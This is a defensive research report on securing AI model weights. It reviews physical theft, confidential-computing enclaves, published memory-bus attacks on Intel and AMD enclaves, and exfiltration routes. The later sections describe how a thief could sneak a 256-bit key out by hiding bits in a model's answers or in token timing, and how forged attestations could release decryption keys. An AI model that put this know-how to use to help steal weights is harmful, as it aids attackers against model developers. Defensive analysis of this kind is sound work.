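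The scores roughly summarize the views of the 32 experts RAND interviewed, most of whom commented on only a minority of the methods. The experts disagreed more about physical attacks than about ordinary hacking, and more about states than about weaker attackers, so the most important scores in the table are the least certain. RAND suspects that its estimates are too low, partly because most of the advanced state operations its interviewees knew of never became public.

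The scores date from 2024, and RAND's 2026 follow-up doesn't update them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same five classes of attacker but study the theft of algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI models. Their participants rated human intelligence and other non-cyber threats as highly feasible for all five classes, even amateurs. These ratings don't show that break-ins have become easier since 2024, because an employee can give away a technique in conversation but can't recite a terabyte of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat weights as easier to protect because an organisation can keep them on a few secured servers, which makes the physical security of those servers more important.

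### Theft for resale and theft of weights

Records of stolen hardware provide little evidence about the theft of weights, because a thief may want a server only for its resale value. A single AI accelerator can cost tens of thousands of dollars. The Chicago data-centre robbery that RAND describes may have been a theft of this kind. RAND's examples of physical attacks include a bank, nuclear power plants, hotel locks and government officials' phones and laptops, but none involves AI weights.

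Whether a stolen server was entering or leaving the data centre helps to distinguish theft of hardware from theft of weights. A new server stolen on its way to the data centre has never held the provider's weights, so its loss costs money but exposes no model. A thief who wanted weights would have more use for a server on its way out, to a repair shop or a buyer of used equipment. Someone who wanted to tamper with a server would prefer to reach it before delivery and then let it arrive, so a late but complete shipment may be a bigger security problem than one that never arrives.

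Stealing hardware can expose the data on it, whatever the thief's motive. RAND describes a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee whose stolen laptop held personal data on 17.5 million veterans and serving military personnel. Similarly, a buyer who finds weights on a second-hand drive could sell or publish them.

A burglary that looks ordinary may also be an attempt to steal weights. RAND notes that capable attackers can anonymously hire local criminals to break into a poorly protected site, at almost no risk to themselves. The burglars might take a whole rack and sell most of it, and an investigator who traced the accelerators to a reseller could conclude that money was the only motive. To find out whether a theft exposed a model, the owner needs an inventory that shows which drives held weights, whether they were encrypted and where the keys were.

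## Can hardware isolation and encrypted memory cover the gap?

Confidential computing extends encryption from the drives to the running machine. The processor sets aside an enclave (also called a trusted execution environment) whose memory even the machine's operating system can't read. The owner of the weights releases the decryption key only after the hardware has shown which program is running in the enclave. A model provider could then use rented servers without exposing its weights to the cloud company that owns the machines.

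### From storage to the accelerator

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to build an inference service this way (Pattern Labs is an AI security company). The design needs an enclave because nobody can yet run a large model on encrypted weights at a practical speed, so the weights have to become readable somewhere. They travel as follows:

1. The owner encrypts the finished weights and puts the file in ordinary cloud storage. The key stays in a key management system.
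2. The server starts an approved program in the enclave, which copies in the encrypted weights. The program contains no secrets, so anyone may inspect it.
3. The enclave generates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. It sends the public one to the key management system in a document that identifies the program and carries the hardware's signature.
4. The key management system checks the document, encrypts the weights' key with the enclave's public key and sends it back. The server's operator carries these messages but can't read the key, because only the enclave has the private half of the pair.
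5. The program decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the trip to the accelerator, which decrypts them inside its own protected memory.

In another version, the accelerator obtains the key itself and the main processor only passes along data that it cannot read.

The signed document in step 3 is called an attestation. As the enclave starts, the hardware takes fingerprints of the software being loaded and signs them. The signature depends on a private key that never leaves the chip. NVIDIA explains in a paper on its H100 GPU that it burns such a key into each GPU during manufacture and destroys every other copy. Whoever checks the attestation sends a new random number each time so that nobody can reuse an old one. They then confirm that the signature leads back to the manufacturer and that the fingerprints match known good versions.

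A badly placed key management system can undo these protections. If it runs in the owner's cloud account, someone who takes over an administrator's login can change the rules on who may decrypt the weights, without attacking the enclave. The owner could run the system on its own machine, but would have to build it securely and connect it over an outside network. The system could also run inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret RAND's two highest security levels as requiring this, though some enclaves have no permanent storage for a key, which makes it awkward. For the riskiest models, they suggest keeping the key management system offline except when a server has to load the weights.

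### What a hostile operator can still do

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker controls everything outside the enclave, including the operating system, the network and the storage. This attacker can copy the weights only in encrypted form, whereas Rinberg and colleagues' attacker can read them. As long as the enclave is secure, an attacker on the server would therefore gain nothing by hiding the copied weights in the model's answers.

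Attestation shows which program is running but not whether it is safe. An approved program with a flaw still passes the check, and an attacker who exploits the flaw can read the weights from inside the enclave. Rinberg and colleagues assume an attacker in this position, so a provider that uses enclaves still has reason to limit outgoing traffic and verify answers.

NVIDIA's scheme relies on processors that protect a whole virtual machine, so the enclave contains an operating system as well as the program, and every extra component may have flaws. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend keeping the enclave small, letting all parties review the source code, and using a build process that others can repeat to confirm that the running program matches the source. The owner must also withdraw approval from old versions, or an attacker could start one with a known flaw and obtain the key.

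A hostile operator can also switch the server off, or keep the encrypted weights in the hope of getting the key later. The design covers only inference, so an unencrypted backup or a copy left over from training is as easy to steal as before.

Among physical attackers, confidential computing is most effective against thieves and insiders. A technician at the server finds no readable file to copy to a portable drive, and a thief who unplugs the server and takes it gets only encrypted data without the key. Someone who tampers with a running server is harder to stop, and whether they succeed depends on which parts of the machine the manufacturers encrypt.

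### Does NVIDIA encrypt the GPU's memory?

Jain and colleagues write that NVIDIA's confidential computing restricts who can read a GPU's main memory but does not encrypt its contents, because decrypting the weights on every pass would slow the model too much. NVIDIA's slides *Hopper Confidential Computing* support this for the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. They describe an access-controlled region of memory where the GPU can work at full speed.

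*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes 256-bit encryption on every path into and out of the GPU for Blackwell, the next generation. The GPU decrypts data on arrival. The paper also mentions keys that encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", which could mean that the memory itself is encrypted. The phrase probably refers to data in transit, though, since the rest of the account does.

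NVIDIA's newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs into one protected domain. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises memory protection but doesn't specify what kind. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026) reports that the system encrypts every bus, but a bus is a link between components, so this doesn't show how the memory itself is protected. Jain and colleagues therefore seem to be right about Hopper and probably about Blackwell, but it is unclear whether they are right about Vera Rubin.

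They are less accurate about NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, which they describe as encrypted on both Hopper and Blackwell. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, only Blackwell encrypts it, and a Hopper server with eight GPUs in protected mode does not. GPUs mostly use this link to exchange intermediate results, so someone who recorded its traffic would probably miss most of the weights.

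Outsiders can check little of this. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) pieces the design together from scattered documents, because only one component, part of the GPU driver, is open source. Where experiments were impossible, the paper offers reasoned guesses. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a set of slides on the same work, reports a gap in the encryption, which covers the contents of the driver's messages to the GPU but not the information about how those messages are queued. The slides still call the technology a major step forward.

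### What each manufacturer excludes

NVIDIA divides physical attacks into two kinds. Nertney and Mandakolathur list "basic physical attacks" as in scope, such as using devices to record traffic on PCIe links or on DDR memory, the server's ordinary memory. With the protection on, a recorder like the one Zhu and colleagues attached to a PCIe link would capture only encrypted data. Nertney and Mandakolathur list "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope but don't define them. Probing the GPU's own memory would presumably be one, because that memory is so hard to reach.

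Intel and AMD make the CPUs that NVIDIA's scheme depends on, and they exclude more attacks than NVIDIA does. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while its TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect virtual machines. Intel's *More Information on Encrypted Memory Frameworks* excludes devices on the memory bus, the wires between processor and memory, from the protection that its memory encryption offers. Intel promises only limited secrecy against someone with physical access, and no protection if that person alters the contents of memory or replays old ones. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) declares physical attacks out of scope for SEV-SNP.

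NVIDIA's stated goal is that a device on the DDR memory bus cannot leak data. But that memory belongs to the main processor, and Nertney and Mandakolathur leave its protection to the processor's manufacturer. Intel and AMD both decline to defend against such a device, so a provider that relied on NVIDIA's statement alone would wrongly think this attack was covered.

### Three attacks on encrypted memory

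In autumn 2025, academic researchers announced three attacks that used a device on the memory bus to defeat the processors' protections. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises the most recent. The Hacker News reported that the equipment for the two earlier attacks was cheap. Intel and AMD described the results and their responses in public notices, including Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

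| Attack | Target | Cost of the device | Result | Manufacturers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon servers with DDR4 memory | Described as cheap, with no figure | Secrets protected by SGX, including attestation keys | Intel: out of scope, no entry in the public catalogue of security flaws |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX on the same generation; AMD SEV-SNP | $50 | Ability to read and change memory protected by SGX; a similar threat to AMD's virtual machines | Intel: out of scope, but an optional setting on newer processors helps; AMD: no fix planned |
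| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, on newer servers with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys from a fully updated Intel server; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine | Intel: still out of scope; AMD: no fix planned |

Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for this attack at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tools a hobbyist might own, so providers can no longer assume that only well-funded laboratories could carry out the attack.

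None of the three attacks stole a model's weights or reached a GPU's memory. The TEE.fail device could monitor only one memory channel, on servers that need at least 16, and the researchers also had to control the operating system. They targeted keys, which are small, but a key may be all a thief needs to steal a model.

Chuang and colleagues could use the stolen attestation key to sign reports that described an unprotected machine as protected. They also passed off another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own, and ran unprotected GPU workloads that appeared protected. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the key management system releases the key that decrypts the weights when it receives a valid attestation. If it accepts a forged one, the thief gets the key and can decrypt the weights on any machine.

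Chuang and colleagues could forge reports for any processor, so a thief could buy a server of the same type as the provider's and extract its key in private. An intruder who had stolen the encrypted weights over the network, and could reach the key management system, might then get a readable copy without entering the data centre. Leaving physical access out of the threat model would hide this risk, because the tampering happens on the thief's own server.

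A provider can close this route by releasing keys only to individual processors that it knows to be in secure buildings. Chuang and colleagues suggest keeping a list of approved processors or checking the server's location, and report that several blockchain projects are adopting these measures. Intel notes that owners can use certificates to identify their own servers during attestation. But a list wouldn't help if someone tampered with a server on it. In one test, the researchers took an application's secret key directly from its enclave, without using a stolen attestation key.

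Intel told the researchers that it could not fix the memory encryption in current processors with an update, so better encryption would need new chips. SGX on personal computers once had stronger encryption, but it covered at most 512 megabytes of memory. Intel accepted weaker encryption on servers to cover up to a terabyte. Chuang and colleagues expect attacks on the memory bus to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

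### Later fixes and new attacks

AMD has defended against at least one physical attack that it considers outside its threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a flaw that could let someone with physical access run their own code on the processor's security unit. In December 2025, AMD released updates for several generations of server processors as an extra layer of defence. It may have been more willing to act because an update could fix the flaw.

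Two attacks from 2026 need no physical access. One of them, Fabricked, lets a hostile cloud operator read the memory of virtual machines protected by SEV-SNP and forge their attestations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*. It exploits the server's start-up firmware, which AMD's threat model treats as untrusted. SEV-SNP is supposed to stop this kind of attacker, so Fabricked is a more basic failure than TEE.fail.

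The second, TDXRay, lets a hostile operator infer sensitive data from virtual machines protected by Intel's TDX, using side channels such as timing. In *TDXRay* (2026), Intel says that software inside the enclave can prevent this if its developers follow Intel's guidance. AMD, in its own *TDXRay*, describes such techniques as known and out of scope for its processors. These techniques reveal which parts of memory a program reads, not what is stored there, so they threaten keys more than weights.

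Relaying another machine's attestation report also remains a problem. A talk on NVIDIA's attestation at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) listed binding separate components into one trusted system as an open challenge. Without that binding, an attacker could relay another machine's report or substitute a part. In Vera Rubin, the system includes dozens of GPUs, processors and switches.

The slowdown from confidential computing has become a weaker reason to go without it. Jain and colleagues cite older measurements of 10 to 20 percent extra delay, and believe that most inference still runs unprotected. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports a test of Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion weights, on recent Blackwell GPUs. Confidential computing reduced throughput by 1 to 7.5 percent, with an average of just under 4 percent. NVIDIA advertises 98 percent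 of normal performance, but only two of the 14 configurations reached that level.

### Scattering the weights

Unlike Rinberg and colleagues, Jain and colleagues trust the server's software and distrust the hardware around it. They intend CloakLM to complement confidential computing, for cases where an attacker obtains a raw copy of the GPU's unencrypted memory or the hardware has no enclave.

Serving software normally stores a model's layers in order, in long unbroken stretches of memory, so a thief with a copy of the memory can easily tell where each layer begins. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters each one across memory in 2-megabyte blocks. The serving software keeps a map of where each block belongs and can reshuffle the blocks from time to time. CloakLM also fills spare capacity on the PCIe link with harmless traffic to slow anyone copying data across it.

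| Measurement | Without CloakLM | With CloakLM |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) in unbroken stretches of memory | 91% | 2.4% |
| Same measure for Qwen 3 (14 billion weights) | 96% | 1.6% |
| Largest model rebuilt from a memory copy in about eight hours | 11 gigabytes | No more than about 64 megabytes |
| Accuracy of a small two-way classifier rebuilt from simulated PCIe traffic | About 90% | About 50%, the same as guessing |
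| Time to copy 48 gigabytes over the PCIe link | 45 seconds | More than 8 minutes |

The defence adds little overhead. Jain and colleagues measured no slowdown in answers when the software reshuffled the blocks only once every thousand or so passes through the model. Loading took 9 seconds longer for the model with 8 billion weights and 35.5 seconds longer for one with 30 billion, and scattering the blocks added about 1.5 seconds per GPU.

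The weights inside each block remain readable and in their original order. At 16 bits per weight, a block holds about a million of them, so a thief gets large, intact pieces of the model but doesn't know how to arrange them. The simulated thief had to find the right order by trial and error. This soon becomes hopeless, because even 64 megabytes makes 32 blocks, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways. A thief who could tell from the weights which blocks belong together wouldn't have to try every order, but Jain and colleagues did not test such a method.

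The stated aim is "cost imposition, not secrecy". But an attack that fails within eight hours doesn't show that rebuilding the model would cost more than training a new one, since a thief who already has the data can keep working for months. The extra PCIe traffic is also a modest obstacle, because eight minutes is short compared with how long the weights stay in memory.

CloakLM does not protect against an attacker who controls the server's software, because that attacker can read the map. A provider could in principle run CloakLM inside an enclave. The enclave would hide the map from the server's operator, and the scattering would make a physical copy of GPU memory harder to use. Jain and colleagues did not test this combination.

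### Where the physical assumption goes

Confidential computing reduces the physical security a provider has to assume and shifts much of it from the server to the chip, but does not remove the assumption. Without an enclave, the provider has to assume that nobody steals, opens or copies from any server that holds readable weights. An enclave lets it tolerate the theft of a server that is switched off, and worry much less about a technician with a portable drive. It must still assume that nobody tampers with a running server, and that nobody has extracted an attestation key from any processor that its key management system accepts. It also has to trust the manufacturers to protect their signing keys and supply chains.

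A provider with its own data centre can reasonably accept this exchange, because it controls physical access and can keep a list of its processors. A provider that rents is in a harder position, because it wants an enclave to protect it from a data centre operator it doesn't fully trust, but Intel and AMD rely on that operator to keep attackers away from the memory bus. Chuang and colleagues found this conflict in many applications that use server enclaves.

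RAND's two highest security levels call for enclaves that resist physical attacks, and according to Intel's and AMD's statements, their memory encryption alone can't be relied on for that. Intel advises customers to understand how the machines they trust are physically protected. A provider that rents machines from a cloud company would therefore have to inspect the company's guards, cameras and maintenance rules, or trust the company's description of them.

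## Which other routes are left out, and do they combine with physical theft?

The threat model leaves out many network attacks as well as physical theft. The verifier that Rinberg and colleagues propose can catch a thief only if the answers sent to customers differ from what an honest server would have produced. Someone who copies the weights from a developer's machine or a backup doesn't need to alter any answers, and someone who wants to imitate the model needs the answers to be genuine.

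### Developer machines and backups

Engineers need a model's weights to train, test or adjust it, so copies exist on many machines besides the inference servers. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* points out that research systems and the credentials for them give attackers more targets. In one of Rinberg and colleagues' examples, a developer uses valid credentials to send a full checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) to an outside cloud storage account. An intruder with stolen credentials could do the same. The verifier would detect neither transfer, because it checks only the answers sent to customers.

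Controlling who can read the weights and where the machines that hold them can connect helps here. Rinberg and colleagues recommend credentials that expire quickly, a review before anyone uses a feature that exposes the model's internals, and a log of who uses special debugging tools. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described tighter isolation for research systems, designed so that breaking into one program would not by itself open a path to the internet. The company was also removing shared services that might be vulnerable and cutting back permissions that are always on. It made these changes because its own models were becoming capable of serious hacking, but the changes would also hinder a person trying to send out the weights.

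Developers often use tools that belong to other companies, which gives attackers more ways in. The commentator thezvi reports in *AI #192* that security testers got into Anthropic's Slack, its internal chat service, through flaws in third-party products. Staff may well discuss in chat where the weights are stored, or paste in a password, even though the weights themselves, which take up terabytes, would not be kept there.

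Backups are a separate problem because organisations keep them on other machines, so that they survive if everything else is lost. A thief who breaks into the backup service can copy the weights without accessing an inference server. Rinberg and colleagues expect the copy to be encrypted, so the thief would also need a key. They recommend protecting backup keys with special hardware, and restricting and logging every restore, because restoring a backup is the normal way to get readable weights from it.

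### Weights that leave with permission

Rinberg and colleagues' list of routes has no category for outsiders who received the weights from the company. Two of the best-known leaks began with weights that the developer had sent out.

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a language model, for download by approved researchers. Within days the full model was on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, according to a letter to Meta from two U.S. senators (2023). Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* traces the leak to a file posted on the web forum 4chan and quotes a response from Meta that did not deny it. Meta didn't say who was responsible. An approved researcher seems the most likely source, but Meta also said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", so the leaker may have obtained the files under false pretences.

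The case of Mistral, a French AI company, is clearer. In late January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. He described it as a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model. The watermark may have helped Mistral identify the customer, though Mensch did not say so.

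Neither leak required anyone to attack an inference server, so checking the servers' answers would have made no difference. Once the files are on someone else's computer, the developer depends on that person's honesty and security. It can choose recipients carefully, bind them by contract and mark each copy, but a mark only helps after the leak. Meta tried to have copies taken down for copyright infringement, which could slow their spread but not reverse it. The senators asked whether Meta had considered offering the model through an API or inside a restricted environment instead. Either option would have kept the weights on Meta's own servers, where egress limits and inference verification could protect them.

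### Side channels and other tenants

A compromised server could leak more data through the pauses between pieces of an answer than through the words. Suppose a server sends an answer in 500 pieces of one token each, and the accomplice can reliably tell a long pause from a short one. The pauses could then carry nearly 500 bits, while the words could carry only 40 if verification limits them to 0.08 bits per token. Network delays would reduce what the pauses can carry, but the verifier checks only the words, so it would count none of the bits sent this way. A trusted machine that releases the pieces at a steady pace would close this route.

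Other cloud customers, called tenants, may also share the hardware, and their programs have their own connections to the outside world. A tenant that managed to read any weights could send them out through those connections, bypassing the API server. This would break Rinberg and colleagues' assumption that the API server is the inference server's only link to the outside.

A tenant might not need any skill to do this. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of a training job on a shared cluster that saves its intermediate files, including weights, where every user of the cluster can read them. A more skilled tenant could watch the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that programs share. When another program uses part of the cache, the tenant's own access to that part slows down, and the tenant can use these delays to work out which memory the other program has been reading. Like the side-channel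 attacks on enclaves, this threatens keys more than weights.

A provider could easily overlook a third risk, which is data left in memory after one customer's job ends. Rinberg and colleagues exclude it by assuming there is no other way out of the server. Jain and colleagues, who worry much more about other tenants, exclude it too. A provider that combined the two defences would still have to make sure someone wipes the memory between jobs. The simplest protection against other tenants is not to share the server, and Rinberg and colleagues advise keeping sensitive jobs on separate machines.

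### Using or imitating the model without its weights

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access the day Anthropic announced the plan, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company, to guess where the model was, according to Fortune (2026).

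This was unauthorised use of a model, and none of the reports describes anyone taking its weights. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* adds that the breach may have exposed other Anthropic models, but it also describes people using a model, for simple jobs such as making websites. In CBS News's *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, Anthropic said it had found no compromise of its own systems and no breach outside a supplier's environment. It said this at the start of its investigation and may have found more later.

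Inference verification would have passed every answer the group received, because the right model produced each one correctly. Stopping such a group requires control over accounts and suppliers. The damage is easier to contain than the damage from stolen weights, since Anthropic can close an account.

Someone with access to a model can still imitate it through distillation. That takes millions of queries, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September 2026, the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and two other federal agencies published an advisory accusing Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. The advisory named six companies and said they had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, according to the news site MeriTalk.

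If the total was 10 billion tokens, a thief limited to 0.08 bits per token could have hidden at most 100 megabytes of weights in them. The limit doesn't matter to an imitator, who uses the text itself. The imitator's model has different weights from the original and is usually weaker. In a memo that April, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that such copies do not match the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

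Rinberg and colleagues say that distillation needs an entirely different set of defences, and suggest limiting how much each customer can request, restricting the sampling options, and hiding or blurring the token probabilities, from which an imitator can learn more than from the words alone. Limits per customer work only if the provider can tell who its customers are, and CyberScoop reports that the accused companies spread their requests over many accounts and platforms. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers it even harder to stop an imitator from buying other people's conversations with the model. Those people may be ordinary customers with ordinary levels of use, so the provider sees little that is unusual.

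### Stealing most of the model one way and the rest another

These routes are more dangerous when combined, because a thief who already has most of what they need from a stolen drive or a copied backup has to send much less over the network.

The table below starts from Brown and colleagues' worked example, in which a thief uses 200,000 accounts to steal a 3.6-terabyte model that compresses to about 112 gigabytes. With verification and 0.08 bits hidden in each token, the thief can steal about 13 megabytes a day.

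| What the thief already has | What still has to cross the network | Time through verified answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 112 gigabytes | 23 years |
| Drives holding nine-tenths of the model | 11 gigabytes | 2.3 years |
| An earlier version, with changes since then that fit in 100 megabytes | 100 megabytes | About a week |
| A complete encrypted copy | A 256-bit key | Half a day, using one account |

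The third row is the most speculative, because the changes made in the final stages of training may be too large to fit in 100 megabytes. A thief with an incomplete copy might also make up for the missing part by training the copy on answers bought through the API.

The last row needs no such luck. Rinberg and colleagues mention this attack themselves. In their example, the attacker copies an encrypted backup and then needs only to extract a small key from the main development server. Inference verification does not cover that server at all, so they had no reason to work out how long the key would take to pass through verified answers. At their leak rate, the calculation is

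256 bits / 0.08 bits per token = 3,200 tokens,

which is about 2,400 words, or seven answers of up to 500 tokens each.

The thief would need at least roughly 3,200 tokens, because the verifier would let through at most 0.08 bits on average. A less efficient code would lengthen the theft, and well-chosen prompts could shorten it. Neither changes the conclusion much, because even a limit 100 times as strict would delay the thief in the table by less than two months with one account, and by less than a day with 100 accounts.

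The thief may not need to hide. An unchecked token can carry 16 bits, so a single answer can carry the whole key in 16 tokens. If the verifier checks one answer in 100, that answer has a 99 percent chance of going unchecked. Random checks work against the theft of weights because a thief must spread the weights over many answers, which isn't necessary for a key. A simple text filter might notice 16 random tokens, but the thief could then return to the slower method.

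The physical half of the attack may look harmless, because a provider that loses an encrypted drive may reasonably conclude that the thief can't read it and treat the loss as an insurance matter. Meanwhile, the security team watching the network sees no large transfer. The provider could still lose the model even if both assessments are correct.

### Keeping the key away from the server

Rinberg and colleagues recommend hardware-protected keys for checkpoints and backups. These keys are usually kept in a hardware security module, which uses a key on request without revealing it. If the key that opens the stolen copy exists only inside such a module, a thief who controls the inference server cannot read it or send it out. The server still holds readable weights in memory, but they are terabytes in size, so limits on outgoing traffic become useful again.

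Whether this works depends on what the module releases. Decrypting terabytes inside the module would be slow, so many systems use it only to unlock a second key, which the server then uses to decrypt the file. The second key is as short as the first and opens the same file. If a provider stores one encrypted file for all its servers, each server would hold the key in memory as it starts up, and a thief would need to control only one server to steal it.

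To avoid this, the provider can have a separate machine decrypt the file and send the weights to the inference server over an encrypted link. The inference server normally has to know the link's own key, but that key decrypts only the link's traffic, not the stored copy. A thief who had also recorded the traffic could still use the key, so the provider would do better to keep the link's key in separate hardware too. Confidential computing also keeps the weights' key from hostile software on the server if the accelerator obtains the key itself, but it doesn't protect the key from the physical attacks that Chuang and colleagues demonstrated.

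Using a different key for every drive and backup also helps, because the keys from a compromised server then open only that server's drives. Rinberg and colleagues suggest changing keys when a model moves from training to serving, so that a key stolen from an inference server would not open an old training backup. The separate hardware must also not decrypt a backup's key just because an inference server requests it. Otherwise the thief could send it the encrypted key from the stolen copy and get it back decrypted.

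When a drive goes missing, the provider should find out which key protects it, re-encrypt any data it still needs under a new key, and then destroy every copy of the old one. Switching its own drives to a new key does not protect the stolen drive if the old key still exists. Destroying the key works only if the thief has not already copied it, so the provider has to act on the day it notices the loss, before it knows whether the thief wanted the weights or the hardware.

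## When is it reasonable to leave physical theft out?

A provider can reasonably leave physical theft out of its network threat model when someone else is responsible for the building and can show that the building's defences would stop the attackers the provider has in mind. Whether anyone can show this depends mostly on who controls the building and how capable the attackers are.

### Four kinds of building

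A developer that runs its own data centre hires the guards, decides who may enter and can inspect any rack. If its network team leaves out physical theft, a facilities team in the same company can handle it, but only if that team knows it must protect the weights as well as the hardware. Guards who think only the accelerators are valuable will stop someone carrying out a server, but may let a technician leave with a broken drive that has no resale value but holds a complete model.

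A developer that rents its servers has less control over them. In February 2026 Anthropic offered its main Claude models directly and through Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says Anthropic expects weights to become harder to protect as new computing capacity comes online at providers whose security is uneven.

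Every additional site gives a thief another chance. Suppose 20 sites held readable weights, and each had a 1 percent chance per year of losing them, independently of the others. The chance of at least one loss in a year would be

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18 percent.

A tenant usually can't post its own guards, so it relies on its contract, visits and audit certificates. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a study by the American think tank FAI, examined widely used standards such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2 and found that data-centre standards rarely require enough protection against stray electromagnetic signals, except at classified sites. The study covered data centres that train models and have a single owner and tenant, but an inference cluster in a shared building is hardly easier to protect. A certificate may therefore be good evidence that a site can keep out burglars, but not that it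 can stop a foreign intelligence service.

If the servers are abroad, the host government is also a possible attacker. It may be able to enter the building legally, order local staff to help and keep the machines for as long as it likes. It also has less reason than a foreign army to fear retaliation. Excluding physical theft is reasonable only if the developer trusts the host government now and expects to keep trusting it for as long as the model is valuable. Keeping the encryption keys in another country would not protect the weights on a running server.

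When the server is on a customer's premises, the person in charge of it may be the thief. Zhu and colleagues' attacker was in this position and had unlimited time alone with the hardware. Excluding physical access would then leave out the main threat. Limits on outgoing traffic would add little protection, because the customer also controls the network.

Some customers, such as defence ministries, may guard their buildings better than the developer could, but may refuse to let the developer see their traffic. Anthropic said in February that it did not monitor the use of Claude Gov, a version for national security work that runs on Amazon's secret and top-secret clouds. A developer can't recompute answers it can't see, so the customer would have to run inference verification itself.

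### Criminals, insiders and states

Leaving out physical theft is easiest to justify when the attackers are remote criminals. They can target hundreds of companies from a country that will not extradite them, and they would lose that protection by entering a building. A provider that worries only about them can reasonably exclude physical theft if it has ordinary locks, guards and encrypted drives.

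For insiders, the provider has to specify which physical acts it excludes. It can exclude the removal of servers but still cover a technician who copies weights or attaches a device. If it writes only "no physical access" in its scope statement, it excludes both.

There are signs that states are already spying on AI companies in person. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times feature whose cases include a bug in an OpenAI meeting room and a Russian charged with stalking staff of the software company Palantir. Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that people using false identities had tried to get jobs there. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors might pressure employees.

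These incidents concern offices and staff, not data centres, and none involved stolen weights. But an intelligence service willing to recruit an engineer would presumably also recruit a data-centre technician. Excluding physical theft by a state is reasonable only if the physical defences were designed with states in mind.

### What RAND's Security Levels imply for the building

RAND's scale has one level of defence for each of its five classes of attacker. Protection is least certain at the highest level, SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes SL5 as security that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the most capable states.

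The experts' scores in RAND's 2024 report give a rough idea of what physical security has to deal with at each level. The scores assume a company with only basic security.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What physical security has to deal with |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | At most a 20 percent chance of direct physical access; infected portable devices are a greater risk |
| SL2 | Lone professionals | The same chances; RAND also requires a key management system, which helps to keep the data on a lost drive unreadable |
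| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | A 40 to 60 percent chance of direct physical access and a 60 to 80 percent chance of successful bribery |
| SL4 | Standard state operations | The same chances, plus a 40 to 60 percent chance of defeating locks, cameras and alarms; RAND calls for enclaves that resist physical attack |
| SL5 | Top-priority state operations | More than an 80 percent chance of successful bribery and of defeating alarms, and a 60 to 80 percent chance of success for an armed team |

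At SL1 and SL2, leaving out physical theft is easy to defend. At SL3, a provider can still leave out burglary by strangers if the site has decent guards, but not theft by its own staff or the landlord's staff. To claim SL4 or SL5, a provider that leaves physical theft out of one analysis needs another, equally demanding analysis that covers it.

### RAND's two designs from August 2026

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out a framework of 262 controls against organised cybercrime and insiders. RAND adapted them from NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, and expects that an organisation can introduce them step by step within six to 12 months.

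The new framework's controls address 31 attack methods that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND's 2024 report identified 38 methods, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* by Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which helped write the RAND report. The framework therefore probably leaves out a few methods that most criminals couldn't carry out, such as an armed break-in.

SL3 probably requires only modest physical security. SP 800-53 has a family of physical controls, and a RAND list of controls for weights includes admitting only authorised people to areas with sensitive data. Rules like this fit a schedule of six to 12 months, which is too short for rebuilding a data centre.

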